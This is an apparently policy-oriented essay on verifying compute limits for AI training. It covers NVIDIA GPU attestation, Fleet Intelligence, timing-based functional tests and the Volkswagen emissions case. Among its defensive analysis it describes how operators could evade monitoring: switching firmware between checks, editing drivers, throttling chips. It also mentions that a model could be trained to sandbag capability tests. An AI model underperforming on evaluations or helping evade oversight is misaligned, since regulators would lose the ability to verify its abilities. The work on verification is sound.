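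Governments could instead try to slow this progress by restricting research or publication. DeepSeek published its methods and released much of the code, so anyone with similar chips could copy the gains. A ban on publishing would have slowed that spread, though DeepSeek would still have had the software. Restricting the research goes further but is much harder to verify, because a few people with a modest number of chips can do useful work. Such rules would also hold back harmless science, including work on making models safer. If Epoch AI is right about data, a ban aimed at algorithms would not address most of the problem.

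Testing the finished models avoids having to estimate progress. A test of dangerous abilities applies however the developer achieved them, so it could have detected a model like DeepSeek-V3, which was far below the computing threshold. But testing happens after training, when the operator already has a model file it can copy. The operator may withhold the model or train it to do badly on the test, and further training can add abilities later. Another problem is that most standard tests become too easy within years or even months, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

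I would combine a falling cap with tests of declared models, since each covers a weakness of the other. Neither helps with a model that the verifier doesn't know about.

### Which part of enforcement fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten, writing for the Existential Risk Observatory, examine what happens to enforcement as thresholds fall. A verifier has to keep monitored facilities from cheating, bring newly made chips under monitoring and find chips that an operator has hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which a measure stops working its "enforcement breaking point", and they argue that the search for hidden chips would be the first to stop working.

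Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence is mostly about cooling. A facility with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is recognisable in satellite images. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Sales records help, but Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think that perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for after further work.

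They expect control of known chips to hold up better because inspectors monitor each chip individually, whatever the threshold. New chips are also fairly easy to track as long as only a few companies make them. If monitoring fails, inspectors can shut down the facility.

The figure of 10,000 is uncertain because, as the paper acknowledges, it rests on one open-source study. In that study, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images missed all four examples under 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may do better, but an operator that disguises its cooling might hide a larger site.

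Even if the figure is right, some proposed caps start below the breaking point. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 10^26 operations in 292 days. A cap of 10^25 therefore requires inspectors to find clusters of 1,000, which satellites may already miss. Violating a cap of 10^27 would take 100,000 chips at first, but only 10,000 after about two years if progress cuts the number needed by a factor of three each year.

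The claim about monitored chips also depends on the analysis leaving out consumer graphics cards. This exclusion is reasonable while a violation takes thousands of data-centre chips. If a violation takes the equivalent of 28 such chips, an operator could use gaming cards that no treaty tracks.

I am also less confident than they are that monitoring individual chips solves the problem of scale. Suppose inspectors can account for 99 per cent of the work of a declared cluster of 10,000 H200s, perhaps by re-running samples of it. Over 292 days, the remaining 1 per cent comes to 10^24 operations. That is too little for a forbidden run of 10^25, but if progress cuts the operations needed by a factor of 6 each year, after two years it is more than three times what the same run would need. Shutting the cluster down would prevent this but would also end the permitted work that monitoring was supposed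 to allow.

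## Nvidia's signed reports on GPU firmware

NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs can sign a report on their firmware with a key that the operator cannot normally read. This process, called attestation, lets a verifier check the firmware without relying on the version number on the operator's screen. NVIDIA also runs a service that collects these reports from whole fleets of GPUs.

### How a GPU proves which firmware it is running

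At the factory, the manufacturer gives each GPU a unique private key, which stays inside the chip. It also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine GPU. The private key and the circuits that protect it form the root of trust, on which every later claim about the chip's software depends. Researchers have extracted secrets from several makers' trusted hardware by physical attack, and an operator could try the same on its own chips because it has unsupervised access to them.

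At start-up, the GPU checks the firmware's signature and also measures the firmware, meaning it computes and stores a hash of each part. It must measure each part before running it, because altered firmware that ran first could supply a false hash.

A remote check then goes as follows:

1. The verifier picks a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the server that contains the GPU.
2. The driver passes the nonce to a small processor inside the GPU, which puts it in a report with the stored measurements and signs the report.
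3. The driver sends back the report and the GPU's certificate.
4. The verifier follows a chain of signatures from that certificate up to NVIDIA's own, and asks whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate on the way.
5. The verifier checks the report's signature with the public key in the certificate, and checks that the report contains the right nonce.
6. The verifier fetches the reference manifests, NVIDIA's signed lists of expected measurements, for the driver and firmware versions on the machine.
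7. If the measurements match the manifests, the GPU passes.

Most of these steps appear in a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, and NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes the services behind the last few. The nonce stops the operator from resending a good report saved earlier. The driver runs on the operator's computer and may not be trustworthy, but here it only carries messages. If it changed a measurement, the signature would no longer match.

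NVIDIA generates the manifests when it builds each driver and firmware release, according to its *Introduction* to the manifest service. Anyone can query the service. *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API*, a page on the wiki of the internet standards body IETF, lists entries such as "NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05", the manifest for driver 535.104.05 on the chip design behind the H100.

### A report that passes and one that fails

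Suppose an inspection agency checks the same GPU twice. Between the checks, the operator obtains a development version of the firmware that NVIDIA signed but never released. This firmware removes a speed limit but has the same version number as the official release. The results below are invented, but nearly all the fields come from NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists what a result contains.

| Field | First check | Second check |
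|---|---|---|
| Nonce matches | True | True |
| GPU's certificate | Valid | Valid |
| Report's signature verified | True | True |
| Firmware version | 96.00.9F.00.01 | 96.00.9F.00.01 |
| Firmware manifest's signature verified | True | True |
| One firmware measurement, expected value | 41c7… | 41c7… |
| The same measurement, reported value | 41c7… | e80b… |
| Measurements match the manifests | Success | Fail |
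| Overall result | True | False |

Attestation is stricter than firmware signing alone. The development version passes the start-up check because NVIDIA's signature on it is genuine, but it fails attestation because the manifest contains only the hash of the official release.

An official firmware release with a mistake like the one in the RTX 3060's driver 470.05 would presumably come with a matching manifest and pass the check. But NVIDIA can now revoke the certificate that signed a manifest, an option it lacked in 2021, and machines that rely on that manifest should then fail their next check. They would still run the firmware, but the agency would know about the failure.

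A failed check doesn't prove cheating. NVIDIA warns that some Hopper-generation GPUs, which include the H100 and H200, can fail after a legitimate repair. The repair burns fuses to permanently disable a faulty memory channel, and drivers older than version 550.127.05 do not recognise the new state. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* also describes an error that occurs when a driver or firmware version has no manifest. If one GPU in a thousand failed for innocent reasons each month, an agency monitoring 100,000 GPUs would have 100 such cases to investigate monthly.

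### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's service for collecting these reports is called Fleet Intelligence. The company made it generally available in May 2026, free of charge, and markets it to data-centre managers mainly as a maintenance tool. In its post introducing the service, NVIDIA describes an agent, a program that the operator installs on each server to read power draw, temperature, memory errors, the state of the connections between GPUs and how busy each GPU is. The agent sends these readings to NVIDIA's cloud, which displays them on a dashboard and warns of faults. NVIDIA publishes the agent's source code, and the agent cannot change the server's configuration.

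The agent also collects the GPU's signed measurements and sends them to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with the manifests and returns a pass or a fail. These checks run once a day or on request.

Fleet Intelligence supports attestation on NVIDIA's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but offers only monitoring on Hopper GPUs. *RPM Installation*, NVIDIA's page of instructions for the agent, adds that attestation applies only to systems outside confidential-computing mode, a setting that protects a customer's data from the owner of the machine. Hopper GPUs can produce signed reports through NVIDIA's separate confidential-computing tools, so the limit comes from the service rather than the chip. The limit still matters for export control because the H200, which the United States now considers for sale to China case by case, is a Hopper GPU.

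The rest of the agent's data is weaker evidence than the signed measurements. NVIDIA's diagram shows that the agent reads the GPUs through the driver on the host computer. An operator could send false power readings by altering the driver or by compiling a changed version of the agent from the public code. The operator can use the public code to confirm what data the agent sends, but NVIDIA and inspectors can't use it to confirm that the published agent is the one running. The operator can also remove the agent with a single command, although NVIDIA would notice that the data had stopped.

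### Which layers the measurements cover

The best evidence on what the GPU measures is an accidental finding reported in the forum thread. The poster who started the thread was studying a Hopper system and had loaded a modified kernel driver, the part of NVIDIA's driver that runs with full control of the host's operating system. Attestation still passed. The poster had assumed that the "driver" manifest contained hashes of the driver, and asked what it did contain.

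According to the reply, the GPU signs measurements of the firmware stored on the card, the fuses, and the firmware that the driver loads into the GPU at start-up. The driver manifest covers this last group. The reply added that "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly." This evidence comes from one test and one short reply, both about Hopper. But the reply explains the test result, and the Fleet Intelligence post also describes a check on firmware.

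| Layer | In the GPU's signed measurements? | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| Fuses | Yes | |
| Firmware stored on the card | Yes | Version number |
| Firmware that the driver loads | Yes | |
| Kernel driver | No | Version number |
| Power limit and similar settings | Not among the items in the reply | Power draw, from the agent |
| Libraries | No | Version of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, from the agent |
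| Cluster network settings | No | Separate attestation for the firmware of network cards and switches |
| Workload | No | How busy each GPU is, from the agent |

The version numbers in the right-hand column are easy to fake because NVIDIA's agent gets the driver, CUDA and operating-system versions from the host. To verify the driver properly, the host's main processor would have to attest to its own software, as the forum poster concluded.

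Network settings are missing for a more principled reason. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, which covers network cards, explains that the manifest lists only measurements that affect the device's security. NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements*, about its networking systems, leaves out any value that changes with the system's configuration. NVIDIA tells verifiers to ignore measurements that have no reference value. These choices make sense if the aim is to find tampering, since customers are meant to choose their own settings and NVIDIA cannot know the right ones in advance. But an administrator would change this kind of setting to join two clusters into one large enough to break a rule.

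Attestation therefore detects only some of the changes that matter to a verifier. The measurements would change if an operator altered the firmware to re-enable a GPU's disabled units or to count only every second operation. But the signed report might not change if an operator edited the kernel driver of a data-centre GPU, as was done to restore direct transfer between two RTX 5090 cards.

### The requirement of November 2026 and the Chip Security Act

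Installing Fleet Intelligence was voluntary when NVIDIA first described the software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to install it. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that NVIDIA intends to use the software to verify the identity and location of exported products, and that it will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. The software covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in Epoch AI's count.

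NVIDIA did not give a start date or the exact method for checking location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It also did not disclose how it would enforce the requirement or what penalties a provider would face, as TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* points out.

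An earlier report by TRT World described a way to estimate a GPU's location by timing messages between it and servers that NVIDIA runs. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a signed reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends a fresh nonce, the GPU that signed it is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. An operator can delay the reply to make the GPU seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer.

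Proving a GPU's location does not prove that its software is unmodified. A provider in Malaysia could prove that every GPU is in the approved building while running a modified driver on all of them. If the GPUs are H200s, Fleet Intelligence would not check their firmware either.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, has a similar focus. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location of advanced AI chips sent abroad, or monitor the inventory, so that nobody can divert them to countries such as China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century, before the Chip Security Act could become law.

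*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The bill defines a chip security mechanism as "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled" or physical, and it counts periodic audits at the customer's site as one option. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require such mechanisms. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that operators can prepare for periodic visits and says inspectors should come at random or at very short notice. The bill's broad definition also allows tracking mechanisms made of software, which a software change can disable. A signed measurement of that software would help, provided the GPU measures the layer where the software runs.

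### What follows from a pass

When a Blackwell GPU passes a check, it means only that the measured firmware matches NVIDIA's manifests for the versions on the machine at that moment. Passing every check for a year therefore does not establish that nobody has made a capability-relevant change.

If NVIDIA released new firmware that let the chip run ten per cent faster, the GPU would pass against the old manifest before the update and against the new one after it. An agency that looked only at the verdict would see two passes. It could detect the update by comparing the version numbers in the result with a list of versions it had tested. But operators would then have to wait for the agency to test each update before installing it, and firmware updates often repair security holes.

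Approved firmware will run any program, so the workload may also change, as DeepSeek's did. An agency could have the host computer attest to the training program as well, and approve each program in advance. This might suit a chatbot service that runs the same code for months, but it would be very hard on researchers, who change their code several times a day.

### Changes between reports

A report covers only one moment, so an operator who had some way to run altered firmware could evade a daily check at a known hour by restoring the approved version just before it and removing it just after. Each change takes a restart and a few minutes, so the GPU could run altered firmware for more than 23 hours a day.

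Unannounced checks at random times are much harder to evade. If the altered firmware runs half the time, each check has an even chance of finding it, and the chance of escaping ten checks is about one in a thousand. An operator that runs it only 5 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of escaping ten checks, and it takes about 90 checks to reduce that to 1 per cent. The deadline for a reply must also be shorter than the time a restart takes, or the operator could switch back to the unaltered firmware before replying. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft that the American research organisation released for public comment in July, attempts to set out how continuous checking should work.

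Even with frequent checks, these reports describe only the firmware the GPU has loaded, not the programs it runs. In *WarpGuard*, Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) try to cover the programs too, using a technique called control-flow attestation. A program consists of short blocks of instructions with jumps between them. Before the program runs, the verifier lists every block and every permitted jump. As the program runs, extra code inside it records which blocks the GPU executes, and the verifier checks this record for jumps that are not on the list.

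A GPU runs thousands of threads (parallel copies of the same instructions) at once, too many to record separately. It executes them in groups of 32, called warps, whose threads normally run the same instruction at the same time. WarpGuard therefore records one entry per warp, which cuts the data by a factor of up to 32. When threads in a warp take different paths, it records one entry for each path.

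Lindenmeier and colleagues tested WarpGuard on a known attack, in which an input too large for its allotted memory overwrites a return address. The GPU then jumps to a function that the program should never run. The program file is unaltered, so its hash still matches, but WarpGuard detected the jump. It also records which GPU programs the host starts, with a hash of each, and could compare them with an approved list. That would bring it close to checking the workload, although in the prototype a person has to make the comparison.

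On a small NVIDIA board for robots and similar devices, WarpGuard slowed eight image-processing models by a factor of 1.9 to 6.9 when it recorded only the start of each function, and by a factor of 15.5 to 120 when it recorded every block. If the lighter version slowed training in a data centre as much, the 292-day run on 1,000 H200s would take between 555 days and five and a half years. Most of the slowdown came from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording code. Some processors have circuits for similar recording that slows programs by less than 5 per cent, so a future GPU might do much better, but NVIDIA offers no public equivalent today.

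Even a fast WarpGuard would not suit an inspection agency as it stands, because it relies on the operating system and the driver being trustworthy. It was designed for a robot whose owner wants to detect an outside attacker. Under a treaty, the suspect is the owner, who controls that software and could use it to give the verifier a false record. WarpGuard also cannot handle GPU code generated while a program runs, which some popular AI tools produce. Finally, a permitted training run and a forbidden one may use the same routines for multiplying matrices, so their records could look much alike.

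### Who checks NVIDIA

IETF's *RFC 9334*, the standard description of remote attestation, separates the device that produces evidence, the party that appraises it and the party that relies on the result. In Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA makes the device, certifies its key, signs its firmware, writes the manifests and appraises the evidence. An inspection agency that received only the verdict would have to trust NVIDIA at every step.

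Others can easily take over some of these roles from NVIDIA. NVIDIA offers a program that lets them appraise the evidence on their own computers, and according to its documentation for network devices, the published reference values help others build verifiers. Intel runs a separate service for checking its own processors together with NVIDIA's GPUs, but Intel describes NVIDIA's service as verifying the GPU, using NVIDIA's manifests. A second appraiser can catch a false verdict but cannot detect an undisclosed function in the official firmware, because the firmware would match the manifest.

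Outsiders also find the system hard to study because NVIDIA has published no full specification. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to use scattered documents and experiments to piece together how Hopper GPUs start up and attest.

Four measures would reduce the need to trust NVIDIA, and they work best together. One is an open root of trust. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched Caliptra in 2022 as a public design for the part of a chip that guards the device's key, measures firmware and signs reports. Anyone can read the design and look for flaws or hidden functions. Fleet Intelligence, by its own description, relies on NVIDIA's root of trust. A GPU with Caliptra would still run a lot of other firmware that the design doesn't cover, and it is difficult to confirm that a finished chip matches the published design.

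For the other firmware, NVIDIA could let independent engineers read the source code, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. They would look for limits that a hidden command can lift and for counters that give false totals. Reviewers miss things, especially in large programs written to mislead them. They would also need to know that the GPU runs the code they read.

Reproducible builds address that last point. A compiler turns source code into a file a machine can run, but the same source often produces slightly different files because the tools insert dates or folder names. In a reproducible build, engineers remove these differences, so anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. Reviewers could then compile the code themselves and compare the file's hash with NVIDIA's manifest. This comparison is designed to expose differences like the one in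 xz, a widely used compression program. In 2024 an attacker hid a backdoor in it using a build script that was in the release files but not in the public source code. NVIDIA would also have to explain how the GPU calculates its measurements. The forum poster asked whether anyone could reproduce them without querying the GPU, and the reply did not offer a way.

A public update log would guard against secret releases. It would list every firmware release and its hash. NVIDIA could add entries but could not remove them unnoticed, because each new state of the log depends mathematically on all earlier entries. Web browsers already use similar logs to catch false website certificates. A verifier would reject any firmware missing from the log, so NVIDIA could not quietly make a special version, with its own manifest, for a single customer. NVIDIA's present manifest service is public, but the company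 controls it and could in principle give different answers to different people. The log would ensure that reviewers know about each release, but it would not show that the release is harmless.

### China's suspicion of backdoors

Operators also have reasons to distrust the system. TRT World reports that China's main cybersecurity regulator has questioned NVIDIA about whether location checks could serve as backdoors that give the United States access to secure systems. NVIDIA denies this. In August 2025, after American commentators and politicians suggested building remote off-switches into exported chips, the company argued that these would give hackers a way in. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes its statement that NVIDIA's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

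The denial is plausible, since the discovery of a backdoor would badly damage NVIDIA's sales worldwide. The Fleet Intelligence agent's open code gives an operator some assurance about the agent, but none about the firmware underneath. Attestation can't rule out a backdoor either, because a GPU with one in its official firmware would pass. Even without a backdoor, NVIDIA could change how a chip behaves by signing an update, although the operator would have to install it.

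Independent review would therefore serve a Chinese operator as much as a foreign inspector. But anyone who checks the firmware's source code for backdoors may also find ordinary flaws, and could use them to break into the same GPUs in American data centres. So NVIDIA and the US government could reasonably refuse Chinese reviewers, but China would have little reason to accept a review by Americans alone.

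## Testing a GPU without trusting its software

An attestation report is only as trustworthy as the key and firmware inside the GPU, and the parties to a treaty may never agree on who should review them. A functional test avoids this problem because the verifier gives the machine a task, checks the answer and measures how long it took, without examining the software.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a verifier can tell from outside that a GPU is busy with other work, even if the operator has altered both the host computer and the GPU's own firmware. The verifier gives the GPU a task, which should take longer if the GPU is also running a language model, because the two compete for resources.

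### Four tests

The first test is a hash puzzle like the ones Ethereum miners solved. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the GPU tries inputs until one of them, hashed together with that number, gives a result below a set target. A GPU that makes R attempts per second, each with probability p of success, needs 1/(R × p) seconds on average. The verifier can check the answer with a single hash. Monfared and colleagues chose a hash function that needs a lot of memory, which makes it harder to pass the work to other kinds of chip.

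The time to solve one puzzle depends heavily on luck, so the verifier must average over many. Under the paper's statistical model, about 23 puzzles are enough to distinguish a GPU at full speed from one at half speed, with a 5 per cent chance of error either way. If the operator diverts only a tenth of the GPU, the verifier needs nearly a thousand.

In the sequential test, the GPU squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed large number, and then does the same to that remainder. One experiment repeated this about a million times. Each step needs the previous result, so extra processors cannot speed up a chain of steps. To keep the whole GPU busy, the researchers ran 128 or 256 chains at once. Solving times varied much less than for the hash puzzles.

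Hashing and squaring use the GPU's general-purpose circuits, but more than 90 per cent of the arithmetic in large language models is matrix multiplication, which runs mostly on specialised circuits called tensor cores. In the matrix test, the GPU therefore multiplies random matrices with 32,768 rows and columns. Each product takes about 7 × 10^13 operations, or 71 milliseconds at an H100's peak 16-bit speed. The verifier can check the GPU's answer without repeating the multiplication. It multiplies both the original matrices and the answer by a random column of zeros and ones, which takes far less work, and checks that the results agree. A wrong answer has at most a 1 in 2 chance of passing one check, and at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five checks used in the study. In practice the verifier must also tolerate small rounding differences.

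The memory-residency test checks whether data is stored in the GPU's own memory. The GPU first fills a large part of that memory with random data, which cannot be compressed. At an unpredictable moment within the next two minutes, the verifier sends new random numbers, and the GPU must compute a hash that depends on both the stored data and these numbers. Computing the hash requires reading the data in an unpredictable order. If the operator has moved the data into the host's memory to make room for a model, the GPU must fetch it over a slower connection, so the answer arrives late.

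### What the experiments found

Monfared and colleagues ran the hash and sequential tests on a T4, a small, older data-centre GPU. They timed each test alone, alongside a small language model that took up 2 gigabytes of memory, and alongside a larger one that took up 9. They also timed the sequential test alongside a 12-gigabyte model. They ran the matrix and memory tests on an H100.

Larger models delayed the hash puzzles and the matrix test more than smaller ones did. The delay in the sequential test depended on how heavily a model used the general-purpose circuits, so the test might miss a program that works mainly on tensor cores. The paper shows most of these delays in graphs, and the main figure it gives is for the memory test. With 60 gigabytes of random data on the H100, moving the data to the host's memory added more than 350 milliseconds. A model with 72 billion parameters left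 too little room for the data, so some of the data spilled into the host's memory and the answers became visibly slower.

In ten-minute runs alongside a working language model, the hash, sequential and matrix tests raised the GPU's power draw because they ran continuously. The hash and sequential tests also noticeably slowed the model's output. The memory test barely affected power or output, but it occupied most of the memory. An honest operator who gives up 60 of an H100's 80 gigabytes can no longer run a large model on it. The memory test would therefore suit chips that are supposed to be idle, for instance during an agreed pause in training, better than chips in commercial use.

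The researchers set no pass or fail times for any particular hardware and did not measure how often the tests would raise false alarms or miss cheating. They describe the results as indications rather than proof. They also leave open how an operator would adapt and how much the timings might reveal about a customer's private work.

The test also cannot distinguish between GPUs of the same model, which a treaty would have to address. Monfared and colleagues propose to identify the model of GPU that answered by its tiny rounding errors, but these are the same for every GPU of that model. An operator with an undeclared H100 could use it to answer the puzzles while the declared one trains an AI model. The researchers accept this because they aim to rule out other types of hardware.

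### The memory test in numbers

According to NVIDIA, the H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which it can read at 3.35 terabytes per second. Its ordinary connection to the host carries 64 gigabytes per second in each direction, or 128 in total. The connection between GPUs in the same server carries about 450 gigabytes per second in each direction, half of the listed 900.

| Where the data is | One-way rate (gigabytes per second) | Time to read 80 gigabytes |
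|---|---|---|
| The GPU's own memory | 3,350 | 0.024 seconds |
| Another GPU in the same server | 450 | 0.18 seconds |
| The host's main memory | 64 | 1.25 seconds |

A verifier could detect a difference of 1.2 seconds even over the internet, but the difference is smaller if the operator moves only some of the data. A verifier who allows 100 milliseconds for variations in the network would fail to detect about 6.4 gigabytes moved to the host's memory, which frees enough space on the GPU for a small language model.

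By the same arithmetic, reading all 60 gigabytes from the host should have added about 0.9 seconds in the experiment. If the real gap was close to the 350 milliseconds reported in the paper, each test read less than half the data. That may not matter if the operator cannot predict which part the GPU will have to read.

Faster connections also narrow the margin. NVIDIA's Grace Hopper combines a host processor and a GPU, and the link between them carries up to 900 gigabytes per second in total. If half of that is available in one direction, fetching 80 gigabytes takes 0.18 seconds. On a server with eight GPUs, the verifier would have to test all eight at once, because otherwise the operator could keep one GPU's data on another.

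### Timed checksums and proofs of erasure

These methods grew out of work on cheap devices, such as sensors, that have no security hardware. In software-based attestation, the verifier asks a device for a checksum of its own memory and times the reply. A well-known example, SWATT, makes the device read its memory in a random order. To hide its changes, malicious software must check every read and substitute the original contents for any altered ones, which delays the reply.

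Researchers later found several attacks on SWATT. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) attributes these attacks mainly to SWATT's improvised checksum and time limits. A device can also cheat by passing the calculation to a faster machine.

A proof of secure erasure does not require the verifier to know what the memory should contain. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed the first such proof in 2010. The verifier sends as much random data as the device can hold. The device must return a hash of all the data, using the last part as the key, so it cannot start computing the hash until everything has arrived. A device that has stored all the data has no room left for another program.

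Sending that much data is slow, so later designs send a short random number and have the device expand it. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) describes drawbacks of two such designs. One takes time that grows with the square of the memory size, and the other is faster but can provably erase only 1/32 of the memory.

Early proofs of erasure also required the verifier to isolate the device, for example in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, so that no other machine could help it. Bursuc and colleagues time the device's answers instead. After the device has stored the data, the verifier asks for randomly chosen blocks, one at a time, and each answer must come back too quickly for a distant helper to have supplied it. In an example from Gil-Pons and colleagues, 71 requests are enough to prove that a device has erased 90 per cent of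 an 8-kilobyte memory, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that a cheat succeeds. This works because a device missing a tenth of the data has about a 0.06 per cent chance of holding all 71 requested blocks.

A tenth of an H100's memory is 8 gigabytes, enough for a useful model. Limiting the hidden space to 80 megabytes would take about 6,900 questions. The helper is also much closer, since the host's memory is in the same server. A request from the GPU to the host takes roughly half a microsecond, which a verifier across town cannot detect in a single reply. Reading tens of gigabytes at once, as Monfared and colleagues do, makes the delay long enough to measure.

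Gil-Pons and colleagues tested seven such methods on three small processors, all with less than half a megabyte of memory, and the slower devices took several seconds. An H100 has about 180,000 times as much memory as the largest of these. Its connections are also much faster, so the difference in memory doesn't rule the method out, but results from sensors are weak evidence of how it would perform on a GPU.

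Even a perfect proof of erasure shows only that the memory was full during the test. It doesn't erase altered firmware in a separate storage chip, and the operator can reload a forbidden program from disk as soon as the test ends.

### SAGE

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) applies the timed checksum to a data-centre GPU, NVIDIA's A100. The verifier loads a small program that computes a checksum over its own code, starting from a fresh random number. The program keeps all the GPU's processing units busy, so an attacker has no spare capacity for extra instructions. If the checksum is correct and on time, the verifier can conclude that the unaltered program controls the GPU. That program then checks the hash of the real workload and starts it. The method does not rely on a secret key inside the GPU.

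The checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, and Ivanov and colleagues set the alarm threshold at 0.4964 seconds. When they added one do-nothing instruction to the program's 428-instruction main loop, the average rose to 0.4977 seconds, and even the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds, just over the threshold. About one in 200 runs of the unmodified program would also raise an alarm and have to start again.

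This precision is impressive, but the result comes from a version without one of the system's defences. In the full design, the program rewrites some of its own instructions as it runs, to stop an attacker from running an altered copy while computing the checksum over an intact one. With that defence, the A100 reached only 75 per cent of its peak speed, which leaves spare capacity that an attacker might use. The researchers could restore full speed, but the verifier's processor then took between 8 and 39 minutes to check the answer.

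SAGE also assumes that the verifier knows the GPU's exact model and clock speed. A clock 0.7 per cent faster than the verifier believed would hide the added instruction. Under a treaty the operator controls the clock, so this assumption is hard to defend. SAGE also requires trust in the GPU driver and in a protected area of the host's Intel processor, where the verifier's program runs. Monfared and colleagues reject such trust because of past attacks on trusted hardware. SAGE is therefore more useful to a customer worried that a cloud server has been hacked than to an inspector who suspects the server's owner.

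### Identifying a GPU from its layout

Timing can also reveal which hardware is running a program. A GPU's processing units are at different distances from its memory, so the same read takes some of them a few clock cycles longer. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) uses an ordinary program to measure these delays and condenses the measurements into a short certificate that anyone can check without a GPU.

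The pattern is stable. On an RTX 5090 that ran at full load for six hours, the delay for a typical unit varied by only 0.09 clock cycles. The pattern also differs between chip designs. An older V100 showed no division, while an H200 split into two halves of 66 units, with a penalty of 31 cycles for crossing between them. The newer B200 consists of two joined chips, and the measurements showed two groups of 74 units. A cloud company that rented out a V100 as an H200 would have trouble faking the H200's pattern.

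The evidence that the method can identify an individual chip is weaker. Alpay and Alpay reliably told an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000, but these are different products. They rely on earlier studies to support telling apart two chips of the same model. They also state that a certificate does not prove that the firmware is unaltered. An operator who controls the driver might be able to return saved measurements. The certificate's hashes would not reveal this, because they can show that nobody changed the numbers afterwards but not that the chip produced them.

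For a verifier, the count of processing units may be as useful as the pattern. The H200 in the study showed 132. A genuine measurement of 144 would prove that somebody had switched on the 12 units that NVIDIA disables, but a count of 132 would not prove that those units were off, because altered firmware could hide them during the measurement.

### Why a slow answer proves so little

The same asymmetry affects every functional test of a machine whose owner may want to look weak. The argument has six steps:

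1. The task is new, so nobody could have computed the answer beforehand.
2. No machine can finish the task sooner than its hardware allows.
3. The verifier uses its own clock and knows that no other machine helped.
4. A correct answer within one second therefore proves that this machine can do the task in one second.
5. The operator can slow the machine at will, by lowering its power limit, adding pauses or giving part of the chip other work.
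6. A slow answer is therefore what a slow machine would give, but also what a fast machine would give if the operator held it back.

The second step holds only if the task has no shortcut. For example, anyone who knows the two prime factors of the large number in the sequential test can skip nearly all the squaring. The third step fails if the operator has a spare GPU of the same model, while the fifth step is almost impossible to dispute.

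Rules on AI hardware mostly set maximums, so the verifier usually needs to show that a GPU cannot exceed a limit, which the test alone cannot prove. Sometimes the verifier can find an upper limit by subtraction. If the verifier knows that a GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, and a test proves that 79 are full of random data, at most one gigabyte is free for anything else. This works because an inspector can identify the physical memory chips, and a software update cannot add more.

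Subtraction works less well for speed, because software can change the total. The chip in the earlier example is capable of a total processing performance of 6,000 but is sold locked at 4,500. An operator who has secretly removed the lock could answer every puzzle at the rate expected of a locked chip and have a quarter of the chip's speed left for undeclared work. The verifier would have to subtract from the silicon's maximum speed instead, and finding that maximum requires the manufacturer's design documents or a teardown.

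### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen exploited the same asymmetry for years. American regulators measured the exhaust of new cars in a laboratory, where each car ran on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation in September 2015, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The software let the emission controls work fully during the test but reduced their effect on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

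Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014 by putting portable instruments in two Volkswagens and a BMW and driving them on public roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, although both passed in the laboratory. The BMW generally stayed within the limit, which made faulty instruments an unlikely explanation. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator retested them and found they still exceeded the limit. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models.

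The software was an official release, so its signatures and hashes would have matched, as with NVIDIA's driver 470.05. A more accurate laboratory instrument would not have helped either, because the cars really were clean during the test.

### Measuring in normal use

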